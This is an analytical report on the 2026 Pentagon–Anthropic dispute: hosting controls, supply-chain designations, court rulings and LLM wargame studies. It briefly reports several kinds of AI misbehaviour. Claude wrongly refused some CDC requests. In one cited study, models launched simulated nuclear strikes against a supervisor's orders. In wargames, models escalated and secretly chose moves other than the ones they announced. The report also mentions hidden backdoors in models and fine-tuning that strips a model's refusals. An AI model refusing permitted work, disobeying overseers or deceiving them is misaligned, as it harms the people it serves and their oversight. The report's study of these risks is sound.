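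Cloud hosting also does not stop people from approving whatever the software recommends. ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* presents killer drones as a smaller danger than generals who trust their dashboards too much. It is an interview with Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote Directive 3000.09.

### Company staff on site

OpenAI assigns engineers and safety researchers with security clearances to the Pentagon's work, and they could notice things that a classifier misses. An engineer working with a targeting team might see that officers approve every suggestion within two seconds, or hear that a new set of location records came from a data broker.

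But staff can watch only the projects they work on, not the millions of people with access to GenAI.mil. Secrecy rules may also prevent an engineer from describing a suspected breach to the executives who would decide whether to end the contract, if those executives lack clearances. Altman reportedly told employees in March that they "do not get to make operational decisions", which fits the support role the contract gives OpenAI's engineers.

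Without staff on site, a developer may have to ask its partners how its model is being used, and asking can be held against it. The Pentagon said an Anthropic executive, talking to a software supplier, had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The District Court found no evidence that Anthropic had tried to stop the use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The Pentagon still cited the episode when it declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a formal finding that shuts a supplier out of defence work.

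### Ending the contract

OpenAI says it could end the agreement if the government broke its terms, but it would first have to discover the breach. A developer that hosts the model itself can switch off access. If the military has its own copy, as with Claude Gov, the developer can refuse to supply new versions, but the existing copy keeps working until the military removes it.

A developer that hosts its services can enforce limits by disabling a customer's access, as Microsoft did in 2025 when it cut off services to an Israeli military unit. Microsoft had enough evidence to act because its business records covered the defence ministry's storage in the Netherlands and its use of AI services, according to Reuters (2025).

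However, Unit 8200 moved its data soon after the first story appeared in August, according to a Guardian report cited in Jewish News' *Microsoft blocks Israel from accessing Gaza intelligence data on its cloud servers*. Israeli military officials said the unit had backed everything up before Microsoft acted in late September, according to Lawfare. The surveillance probably continued without Microsoft. The Pentagon could also switch suppliers, as it did when it moved Maven off Claude.

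### Models released with their weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds, it loses every control that depends on hosting the model. It receives no record of users' prompts and, as Meta found with Llama, cannot cut off their access. It can sue someone who breaks the licence, but only if it learns of the breach and can bring the user before a court.

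Trained refusals come with a model's weights, but users can modify the model to refuse less. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20b refused 97% of the veterans' questions, and a military model that EdgeRunner built on it refused almost as often. FitzGerald and colleagues report that after EdgeRunner modified its model to reduce refusals, the model answered about 70% of the questions and did only slightly worse on other military tasks.

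Ansari notes that controls outside a model can survive this kind of modification, but only if the model runs on a platform that somebody else controls. A military with a downloaded copy can avoid such platforms and can also put the model on a device. OpenAI's promise to keep its models in the cloud covers those it supplies under its Pentagon contract, while gpt-oss-20b is small enough to run on a good laptop. That model is far less capable than OpenAI's best models, whose weights the company can keep private, but OpenAI cannot take back the copies people already have.

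## How the US government responded when Anthropic refused its terms

The Pentagon treated Anthropic's refusal of its contract terms as a security threat, even though the company could not see or switch off the copies of Claude that the military already had. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude without limits. In March, it twice declared the company a supply chain risk, each time under a different law. One court struck down the first designation in August, and another upheld the second in September.

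### The talks and the Venezuela raid

Until then the government had treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier. The company got a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in August 2025 it agreed to offer Claude to all three branches of government. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that nobody had documented a concern about Anthropic as a supply chain risk in its several years of work with federal agencies.

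When the Pentagon demanded in autumn 2025 that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses", Anthropic dropped all its restrictions except those on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. From early December to early March, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator, exchanged emails and draft contract language. Amodei explained the proposed limits in detail on 15 January. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

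The two sides understood one part of the talks very differently. Michael said in a court declaration that at a meeting on 4 December, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a red line. Anthropic was offering some flexibility, but to a military planner the offer could mean an officer having to phone a company in the middle of an attack.

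On 3 January 2026, a raid in Venezuela captured Maduro. Michael later wrote that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, and that this raised "material doubts" about whether the company would make its software stop working. Anthropic submitted press reports to the court which said the company had raised concerns with Palantir about its technology's role in the raid. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026), which summarises the appeals court's opinion.

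The record does not show whether the executive was worried about the operation's morality, its legality or Claude's ability to do the job. Since nothing suggests that Anthropic tried to stop the use, the episode is weak evidence that it would sabotage anything. But a military customer could reasonably wonder why a supplier was asking about a secret operation, and what it would have done if it had objected to the answer.

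By February both sides were also arguing in public. Amodei had called for firm limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons in his January essay and again in a New York Times interview. Hegseth had said the department would not use models "that won't allow you to fight wars".

### The deadline and the federal ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. The court relied on an account of the meeting by Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of policy, which the government did not dispute. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". But he said the department had many other suppliers, which had never raised such concerns and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide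 Claude without the restrictions.

Amodei refused the terms in a public statement on 26 February, saying that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree to them. At 3:47 p.m. on the Friday, before the deadline, President Trump used Truth Social to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY" and threatened civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the transition.

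A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the department to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. He accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and added a much broader penalty, barring every contractor, supplier and partner of the US military from doing any business with Anthropic. OpenAI signed its own agreement for classified networks the same day.

Civilian agencies acted quickly. The General Services Administration suspended Anthropic's models on its government AI platform, and the federal personnel office blocked Claude. The Treasury announced on the Monday that it was ending all use of the company's products.

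Michael wrote a memorandum justifying the designation on 2 March, after it had been announced. Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The Pentagon's chief information officer then told the department to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

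### What each form of pressure rests on

The Pentagon could have bought its AI elsewhere, as both sides accepted, and Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, left it free to do so. Federal rules also let agencies suspend or debar a contractor, normally after giving it notice and a chance to respond. Notice & Comment, a Yale blog on administrative law, notes that the Pentagon used a rarely used law instead of these ordinary channels.

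The military got Claude mainly through other companies' products, and ending Anthropic's own contract would not have removed Claude from them. This was the government's best reason for going further. Lin replied that ordinary debarment also restricts subcontracting, and that Michael had not given this reason in his memorandum.

The Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, lets the president make companies put defence orders ahead of other customers' orders. The government never used it against Anthropic and, according to Lawfare, had apparently dropped the idea by the Friday. No court therefore had to decide whether the act could make a company sell on terms it had rejected, or retrain a model to refuse less. Either would go well beyond prioritising defence orders.

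The threat still mattered in court because it implied that Claude was essential to national security, which conflicted with the designation's implication that Claude endangered it. The two positions can be partly reconciled, since a supplier's unreliability matters most when a customer depends on its product. But a department that seriously feared sabotage by Anthropic would be very unlikely to consider forcing the company to supply more software.

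For the designations themselves, Hegseth used two procurement laws:

- The 2010 law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) covers information technology for national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, command or weapons. Under this law, a supply chain risk exists if an "adversary" might sabotage such a system, add unwanted functions to it with malicious intent or undermine it in some other way, so as to spy on it or impair its operation. The secretary must consult officials, find in writing that exclusion is necessary and that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and explain the decision to Congress.
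- The 2018 law (41 U.S.C. § 4713), the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, has a broader definition. It covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to deny its function, among other harms. A company can challenge its exclusion only in the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit. It has 60 days from the notice to do so, as Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*, explains.

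Hegseth's ban on all business with Anthropic had no basis in the 2010 law, and the government eventually conceded this. Early in the California case, the Justice Department said contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon. The designation under that law would not even stop them using Claude under a general licence to write software for a national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a summary from the law firm Wiley. But Hegseth never withdrew his post, and the government's lawyer would not agree to a court order blocking it.

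### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

Michael's four-page memorandum contains most of the Pentagon's reasoning. He made five main points:

- Anthropic can change Claude's guardrails and weights, so it could disable the model or alter its behaviour during a war if it felt that someone had crossed its red lines.
- Nobody can fully inspect a large AI model. The Pentagon would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party", possibly with hidden biases or backdoors.
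- The model's performance could drift as Anthropic introduced new data.
- By insisting on terms stricter than the law and on a role in approving exceptions, Anthropic was seeking a veto over operations.
- Anthropic had used private negotiations for publicity, had become "increasingly hostile" in the press, and had questioned a use of Claude that its existing terms clearly allowed.

The most alarming claim, which Michael made on 17 March, was that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation. This was wrong, because Anthropic had no access to models that the Pentagon had already installed. Michael left the claim out of his next declaration a week later. The government then argued that its "true concern" was that Anthropic could secretly alter future versions before delivery.

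That argument is more serious because the Pentagon tests every new version in only a sample of situations, and a model trained to misbehave in rare circumstances might pass. The department also can't keep using an old model while its rivals upgrade. A model could also fail without anyone intending it. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. A similar refusal in combat could get people killed.

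But the same risk exists with any developer's model. The government accepted that Claude's technology was no more dangerous than other "black box" models, so Anthropic differed from other developers only in how much the government trusted it. The government never identified an attempt by the company to interfere with the military's use of Claude. It distrusted Anthropic mainly because of the disputed contract terms, the public statements and the question about the operation.

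The Pentagon's process also weakens the case. Michael was assessing a company while still negotiating with it. The department's regulations assign the risk assessment under the 2010 law to the under secretary for intelligence, although Michael said his office had taken over this job for AI after a reorganisation. He finished the memorandum one business day after Hegseth publicly announced the outcome.

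### The two rulings

Anthropic sued in both courts on 9 March. Lin temporarily blocked the ban and the 2010 designation on 26 March. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the 2018 designation while it considered the case. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* reported that the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against having judges manage military purchases of AI during a war. The final rulings differed on nearly every point.

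| Issue | Judge Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| What the court reviewed | The 2010 designation and Trump's and Hegseth's February orders | The 2018 designation |
| Who or what counts as a risk | An adversary that may covertly sabotage or subvert a system | Any person who may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Does the supplier need a bad motive? | Yes | No |
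| Notice | Anthropic should have had a chance to respond first | A chance to respond afterwards was enough |
| Free speech | The government punished Anthropic for public criticism | The Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Less intrusive measures | The Pentagon did not seriously consider any | It could make a "clean break" |
| Result | Designation struck down, ban and boycott blocked | Designation upheld, 2 to 1 |

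#### The definition and the supplier's motive

Lin read the 2010 law as aimed at hidden attacks. Congress had worried about counterfeit parts and malicious code, whereas Anthropic had stated its conditions openly. She wrote that a technology supplier does not become an adversary because it asks probing questions or "stubbornly insists on particular contracting terms".

The government's best reply was that the law concerns risk, so the Pentagon should not have to wait for an actual attack, and that judges should defer to the military's predictions about its own suppliers. Lin accepted the need for deference but wanted at least some concrete reason to suspect sabotage, and she found none.

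In the D.C. Circuit, Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law does not require hostility. He had "no reason to doubt" that Anthropic shapes Claude with "noble intentions", but said the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic influences each new version through training, and the Pentagon needs new versions because it cannot use systems "trapped in amber". Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that Katsas described the "deeply sobering prospect" that an overly constrained model might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

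Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, concluding that Anthropic did not meet even the 2018 definition. The law lists "manipulate" alongside phrases such as "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", so in her view it covers only deliberately subversive and deceptive manipulation, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of limits that the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

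In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) makes the related criticism that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, although Congress's own words point to different threats.

The majority's best textual argument is that the 2018 law refers to "any person" where the 2010 law refers to "an adversary", so Congress evidently wanted to cover more people. But Henderson's argument is about what someone has to do to pose a risk, and that wording settles only who can pose one.

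Her reading also seems better in practice, because the majority's sets no clear limit on which AI developers the Pentagon can designate. Every AI developer shapes its models through training, and none can fully predict how they will behave. If OpenAI controls its own classifiers on the Pentagon's system, as it says, it has more power than Anthropic had to interrupt the military's use of a model. On the majority's reading, the Pentagon could probably designate OpenAI too if their contract talks broke down.

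The same disagreement extends to whether less intrusive measures would have been enough. At the May hearing, Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, argued that the Pentagon could control the risk by deciding which new versions to buy, according to Courthouse News. The majority answered that checking every contractor's use of Claude would be slow, costly and uncertain, which is a fair point because Claude is found in many other products. Lin's objection under the 2010 law was narrower. She said Hegseth had to explain to Congress which alternatives he had considered, and his letters did not discuss any.

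#### Notice

Anthropic knew by 24 February that it might face a designation, but not why the Pentagon considered it dangerous. Anthropic (2026) says in its brief to the D.C. Circuit that it did not receive the determination until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

Lin held that this violated the company's right to due process under the Fifth Amendment. The government had shown no emergency, and it had wrongly believed that Anthropic could control installed models, a mistake the company could easily have corrected. She relied partly on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier. In that case, the government had labelled Hesai a "Chinese military company", and the court held that Hesai should have received notice and a chance to respond.

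The D.C. Circuit majority treated any failure to follow the 2018 law's notice rules as harmless. Anthropic had since seen the Pentagon's materials and responded, and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to change his mind. The majority also held that the need to act quickly justified acting before hearing from the company.

Hegseth might have been more open to a private objection made before he publicly called his decision "final", although his refusal is some evidence that he would have rejected that too. Officials rarely reverse such a public commitment, and the memorandum was written after he had made it. The claim of urgency is also hard to reconcile with the decision to keep using Claude for up to six months.

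#### Free speech

Anthropic refused the government's terms and criticised the government in the same week, so the courts had to decide which one caused the designation. This mattered because the government may refuse to buy from a company that won't accept its terms, but may not punish a company for criticising it.

Lin found that the criticism was a substantial cause. Trump and Hegseth attacked Anthropic's ideology and rhetoric, and acted a day after Amodei's public statement. Michael's memorandum also cited the company's behaviour in the press as a reason the risk had grown. The government replied that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused quietly, and that it would not have kept negotiating if the aim had been to punish speech. Lin thought the evidence fitted a different explanation, that officials wanted to make a public example of Anthropic and then quietly reach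 a deal.

The D.C. Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety but found no link between that advocacy and the exclusion. It held that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic would not accept a term the Pentagon considered essential. This is plausible, because Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years while the Pentagon bought Claude, and the designation came only after Anthropic rejected the term.

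The government conceded in the California case that Anthropic might secretly alter future models whatever the contract allowed, which counts against that explanation. As Lin pointed out, signing on 27 February would then not have removed the supposed risk. If the refusal was the real problem, signing should have solved it. Lin has the stronger argument, especially about the February posts, which are plainly hostile to Anthropic's views.

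### How both rulings can stand

The government told the D.C. Circuit in early September that the two designations were "distinct agency actions", according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026). The majority agreed. It had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the 2010 definition but said they did not control a case under the 2018 law. Because the 2010 definition is narrower, a company can fall outside it and still meet the 2018 one.

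The constitutional findings are harder to reconcile, because free speech and due process rights do not depend on which procurement law the government picks. Both designations came from the same officials in the same week and relied on the same memorandum. The findings differ partly because Lin judged the 2010 designation together with the February posts, which contained the harshest language and broadest penalties, while the D.C. Circuit ruled only on the exclusion under the 2018 law. Neither court has to follow the other, and appeals from Lin's court go to the Ninth Circuit, so the disagreement can last until the Supreme Court settles it or one of the rulings is overturned on appeal.

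The Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems, including those that contractors supply. Trump's ban on federal use and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic remain blocked, so civilian agencies can buy Claude, and a defence contractor can use it in work unrelated to the military.

### What the dispute cost Anthropic

Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50 to 100 percent and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. More than 100 business customers contacted the company because they were worried about the designation. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic millions of dollars a year, switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration.

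These are the company's own figures, and the revenue estimate assumes that all the penalties take effect. Lin's orders have blocked the broadest penalties since March. The government cited Anthropic's growing revenue in spring 2026 as evidence that the designation had done little harm. Lin gave this argument little weight because her first order was already protecting the company by then. The designation did not cut Anthropic off from investors. In November the company completed the largest initial public offering on record, the Associated Press reported.

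### How rivals and the industry reacted

OpenAI, Google and SpaceX gained military business from the government's break with Anthropic, but some employees of Anthropic's competitors supported it in court. Employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In the California case, 38 people from major AI companies argued that the government's actions would discourage experts from openly debating AI's risks.

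Four technology trade associations also filed a joint brief for Anthropic. They had a commercial reason, because their members sell to the government and could face the same treatment. In the California case, trade groups described frozen partnerships and companies that did not know whether they had to remove Claude-assisted work from their products. Matt Schruers, who runs one of the associations, said after the April decision that the Pentagon's actions and the ruling had created "substantial business uncertainty", according to PBS's *Appeals court decides against Anthropic in latest round of its AI battle*. Retired senior officers and 149 former judges also supported Anthropic.

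### Continued government interest in Anthropic's models

Other parts of the government kept working with Anthropic. On 7 April, after briefing senior officials at several agencies, the company announced Project Glasswing, an effort to use its new Mythos model to defend software against cyberattacks. On 17 April, Amodei and White House officials discussed possible cooperation. Around the same time, according to press reports cited by Lin, the White House budget office was preparing rules for agencies to use Mythos, and NASA and the National Security Agency had begun deploying it.

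Lin saw this as further evidence that the government did not really believe Anthropic would sabotage its own models. When the Pentagon, which includes the National Security Agency, ordered all Anthropic products off its systems, it didn't distinguish between a tool for finding software flaws and one built into a targeting system. The government might reasonably answer that the first is less dangerous to rely on.

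Relations worsened again in June over an issue separate from the contract terms in the two lawsuits. The government used export-control powers to make Anthropic block access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to the Washington Examiner opinion piece *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war*. The piece called the action "rushed, opaque, and legally dubious".

### The appeals

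Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Its petition makes four arguments, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Asks Full D.C. Circuit to Rehear Challenge* (2026) describes them:

- The majority's definition gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility.
- Hegseth skipped the notice that Congress required and justified this with one sentence about urgency.
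- An American company received less procedural protection than alleged foreign terrorist organisations do.
- The majority found no retaliation despite Hegseth's own words about Anthropic's "ideology".

Full-court rehearings are rare, but Morse (2026) considers one likely in Anthropic's case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). In three major cases since 2018, the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive. The rehearing petition was apparently still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November. If it fails, Anthropic could turn to the Supreme Court.

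The government appealed Lin's March order to the Ninth Circuit, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Bot Mutiny cites a WIRED report that litigation over the two rulings could last for years.

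## Whether developers or governments should set the limits on military use

Two courts have ruled on how the Pentagon treated Anthropic, but neither decided who should set the limits on military AI. Those who want developers to set limits argue that models are unreliable, that surveillance law is out of date, and that a supplier may refuse work. The Pentagon and its supporters cite democratic accountability, military risk and competition in response. Other critics think even Anthropic's red lines permit too much.

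### Models are too unreliable for lethal decisions

Amodei argues that Anthropic should not yet supply Claude for fully autonomous weapons. He says that today's frontier models make too many mistakes to choose and attack targets without a person, and that a company should not knowingly sell a product that endangers soldiers and civilians. In Anthropic's February statement, he added that the weapons would need guardrails that "don't exist today", and that the Pentagon had not accepted his offer of joint research on reliability.

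The Pentagon can reply that it does not have to take a supplier's word for this. Directive 3000.09 already requires testing, and the military suffers the consequences if a weapon fails. A weapon also needs only to outperform the alternative, which may be a tired officer using old records. The strike on the school in Minab apparently began when a person failed to update a file.

That reply is fair, but it depends on the testing taking place. Hegseth has set up a board that can waive such requirements, and a developer usually knows more than its customer about how its model fails. The reply is stronger against a permanent company ban than against the temporary one Amodei proposes.

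### What simulated crises show about reliability

Nobody has published failure rates for a frontier model in a real weapon. The closest public evidence comes from wargames in which language models play governments or commanders.

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known early experiment, described in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*. In each 14-day simulation, eight AI "nations" running on the same model chose daily from 27 actions, ranging from peace talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models in three starting situations, ten times each. Every model escalated early on, even when the simulation began without a conflict.

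GPT-4 and Claude 2 never used nuclear weapons, while GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so in 0.1 to 0.2% of their actions. A version of GPT-4 without safety training did so in about 7% of its actions, and its stated reason for one strike was "We have it! Let's use it." All these models are now obsolete, and the researchers called the work a proof of concept.

Later experiments used newer models and different set-ups:

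- Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, had models choose what to strike in simulated conflicts in three regions.
- Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had models play the leaders of two nuclear powers. Each turn they announced one move and could secretly choose another.
- *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026) changed the rules of a strategic game to see what made war more likely.
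- Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked for one multiple-choice recommendation at a time, in 151 scenarios written by experts. Half of the scenarios were crises, and real countries took the leading role.

| Study | Models | Runs | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drinkall | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5, Llama 3.1 | 90 games | All three models struck civilian objects, from 0.9 times per game (Gemini) to 3.5 (Llama) |
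| Payne | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 3 Flash | 21 games | Tactical nuclear weapons used in 95% of games; all-out nuclear war reached three times, only once by choice |
| *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* | Four, including GPT-5 | 320 games | War in 65% of standard games, 100% when players knew which round was the last, 42.5% when they could communicate |
| Jensen and colleagues | Eight, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | About 380,000 answers | Nuclear threat or use in 8 to 23% of crisis answers, depending on the model; actual use in under 2% |

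The gap between the 95% and the 2% is smaller than it looks, because Payne counted games in which either side used a nuclear weapon at least once, and an average game contained about 31 decisions. If each decision carried an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, almost half of games that length would include at least one such decision.

The rules of Payne's game probably explain much of the rest. In each turn, the side that escalates further gains territory, and a large enough lead wins the game, so a model that backs down usually loses. No model chose any of the eight available concessions. The threat of defeat also mattered. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne cautions that 21 games are too few to establish all his findings statistically.

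Jensen and colleagues provide the best evidence of unreliability, because they asked each model every question five times. A model gave the same answer all five times in only 43% of the crisis prompts. In 24%, it chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. On average, the models made nuclear choices 10% of the time when advising the United States and 31% of the time when advising North Korea. Some of that difference may be realistic, since countries have different nuclear doctrines.

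Careful use can reduce escalation by language models. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, reran part of the 2024 experiment with a small model from Mistral. Average escalation fell by 48% when they turned down the setting that makes answers more random, and by 57% when they instead told the model to think about de-escalation before acting. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. But they tested only one model, ten times per setting, and it still escalated somewhat. Both changes also depend on how the military sets up and instructs the model, which a developer often cannot see on a classified network.

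Few of these experiments include people for comparison. In *LLMs as Strategic Actors*, Solopova, Skorik and colleagues (2026) gave six models the same four exercises as groups of MBA students. The models made the same choice as the students 25 to 54% of the time in the first round, and 16 to 33% in the second. Both the students and the models chose harsher actions as the exercises went on, so escalation is not unique to AI. The models mostly justified their choices in terms of cooperation and stability. The study does not show how the models would compare with experienced officers.

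The models in these games read descriptions and picked from a menu, so none of this tests a weapon that attacks on its own. Such a weapon has to recognise a vehicle through smoke, notice that soldiers are surrendering and cope with jamming. Drinkall's models came closest to these tasks, but they too chose strikes from a written list. No study measured how often a model mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, or whether a soldier would do better. The researchers also used publicly available models, which may behave differently from versions adapted for the military.

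The experiments therefore support Amodei's first premise only indirectly. A model that changes its answer when someone repeats the question is poorly suited to making any lethal decision, but no one knows how often it would hit the wrong target.

Concerns about escalation bear directly on military planning and advice, which Anthropic allows. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that no method exists to verify that an advanced model will avoid decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation. It cites a 2025 study of 12 models in which some launched simulated nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. Anthropic can answer that a person can reject bad advice, but this protects against escalation only if the person has the time and confidence to do so.

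### Surveillance law was written before AI could combine scattered data

Amodei's argument about surveillance is stronger because it does not depend on how good the models are. He argues that agencies can lawfully buy Americans' data and that AI can now turn it into profiles of everyone, so developers should themselves rule out mass domestic surveillance until the law changes.

Critics mostly accept the premises but reject the conclusion. Tech Policy Press's *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* calls the practice "reverse regulation" because private firms dictate terms to public institutions. The article says such terms are legal and common, but people should hesitate before letting companies use their leverage to settle basic questions of privacy and national security. The Pentagon could add that Congress has considered banning these purchases but has not done so.

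But Congress's inaction is weak evidence of approval, since the Senate never voted on the ban the House passed. A contract term also takes no power from elected lawmakers, because Congress can still legislate in either direction. The main weakness of a contract term is that it covers only one supplier. An agency that cannot use Claude to profile a city can look for a developer that allows it, whereas a statute would bind the agency whichever model it used.

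### A supplier may refuse to take part

Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* describes the conflict as a fairly ordinary disagreement over procurement. In its view, buyers in a market economy choose what to buy and companies choose what to sell, so the Pentagon and Anthropic may each reject the other's terms. Four technology trade groups take a similar view in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). They warn that if the government can turn a dispute over commercial terms into a security designation, companies will reconsider whether selling to it is worth the risk.

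The Institute for Human Rights and Business makes a moral version of the argument in *Anthropic's line in the sand*. It argues that because companies choose their clients, contracts and safeguards, they cannot disclaim all responsibility for what clients do with their technology, and should decline work that would make them complicit in abuse.

The usual reply is that attaching conditions to a sale, unlike declining to sell, gives a company some say over what soldiers do. President Trump put this more bluntly when he accused Anthropic of trying to make the Pentagon obey its "Terms of Service instead of our Constitution". But the conditions bind the government only if it agrees to them, and the Pentagon had used Claude under such conditions before it objected.

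Neither side really disputes a developer's right to refuse, but that right does not determine where the limits should be, because it protects xAI's decision to accept any lawful use as much as Anthropic's refusal to do so.

### Elected governments answer for war

Hegseth's main argument of principle is that the government, not the vendor, should decide what counts as lawful military use. This follows a familiar argument from democratic theory that people who answer to the public should make decisions about war and surveillance, because those decisions affect everyone. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but the public did not elect Anthropic's Amodei. The Wire's *Why Pentagon's Blacklisting of Claude Exposes a Vacuum in International Humanitarian Law* presents the demand for "all lawful purposes" as a claim of sovereignty. On this view, no state accepts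 that a contractor can restrict its defence powers through a contract or computer code.

*The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026), from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution, notes that Anthropic and other frontier developers spent years comparing AI to nuclear weapons and calling for non-proliferation measures. Their own comparison makes it easier for the government to argue that a private company should not have discretion over the use of such a powerful technology. This is awkward for Anthropic, but the comparison does not justify an "any lawful use" standard, because states control nuclear weapons through treaties, statutes and inspections as well as through their defence ministries.

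Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute also objects to the companies' role, but for a different reason. She told The Intercept that it is worrying to give private corporations power over "determinations in warfare that are ultimately state obligations", by which she meant both the guardrails that constrain a military and the recommendations of targets. Her argument therefore counts against letting Anthropic decide which uses are too dangerous, and also against the Pentagon removing every limit and letting a commercial model propose targets. Both would leave part of a state's duty to protect civilians in war to a company or its product.

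In the long run, democratic accountability is the best argument against company limits, but there is little of it at present. Hegseth imposed the "any lawful use" policy by memorandum, without a vote in Congress. The contracts are largely secret, so voters cannot judge them. Government lawyers also make the initial judgment of what counts as "lawful use". *The Pentagon/Anthropic Clash Over Military AI Guardrails* (2026), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, says the phrase raises particular concern given how the current administration understands its duties under the laws of war. Democratic accountability is a strong reason for Congress to set the limits, but a much weaker reason for a developer to drop its own before Congress has done so.

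### A supplier's veto endangers operations

Military planners object on more practical grounds that a supplier that can change the rules or insist on being consulted could interrupt an operation once people depend on its model for targeting or planning. According to Opinio Juris, defence officials add that operations take place in "grey zones", where nobody writing a contract can foresee every case. They conclude that the supplier should have no say after the sale.

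Built In's *Why Did the Pentagon Turn on Anthropic?* argues that a laboratory can change its rules faster than a government can rewrite contracts or retrain staff, so a model might refuse a task today that it performed yesterday. CEPA, a Washington think tank, notes that, from the government's point of view, limits built into a model also reduce the military's speed and scale.

Anthropic says that, to its knowledge, the two exclusions had not slowed the military's adoption of Claude. The risk of an overnight change also applies mainly to models that the developer hosts and updates itself, unlike the copies of Claude that the Pentagon held.

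The objection is therefore a good one against vague limits and exceptions that require a phone call during a battle, but it is much weaker against a fixed exclusion that both sides agree on in advance. Commanders already plan around fixed limits, such as missile ranges and rules of engagement. A contract could also freeze the supplier's rules for its whole term, with a long notice period before any change.

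The Internet Governance Project's *What Everyone Is Missing About Anthropic and the Pentagon* (2026) argues that the Pentagon's demands are dangerous even where they cross no obvious legal line. It says that flexible terms of use erode human judgment in ways that are hard to see and even harder to reverse.

### Rivals and adversaries will supply the capability anyway

Some argue that a developer achieves nothing by refusing a military contract, because another will take it and the company that cared most will have lost its influence. Just Security rejects a business version of this argument, in which an executive reasons that if the Pentagon is going to deploy AI anyway, it should be their company's. Google could make a similar defence, Nolan reports, since it is not the only company to have accepted these terms.

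The premise about rivals has proved largely true, since ChatGPT and Grok have replaced Claude in Maven, but the conclusion does not quite follow. Just Security argues that a company that undercuts a rival's refusal destroys the remaining credibility of the whole industry's safety commitments. The refusal also drew public attention to purchased data, and after a backlash OpenAI added a clause on that subject to its own agreement.

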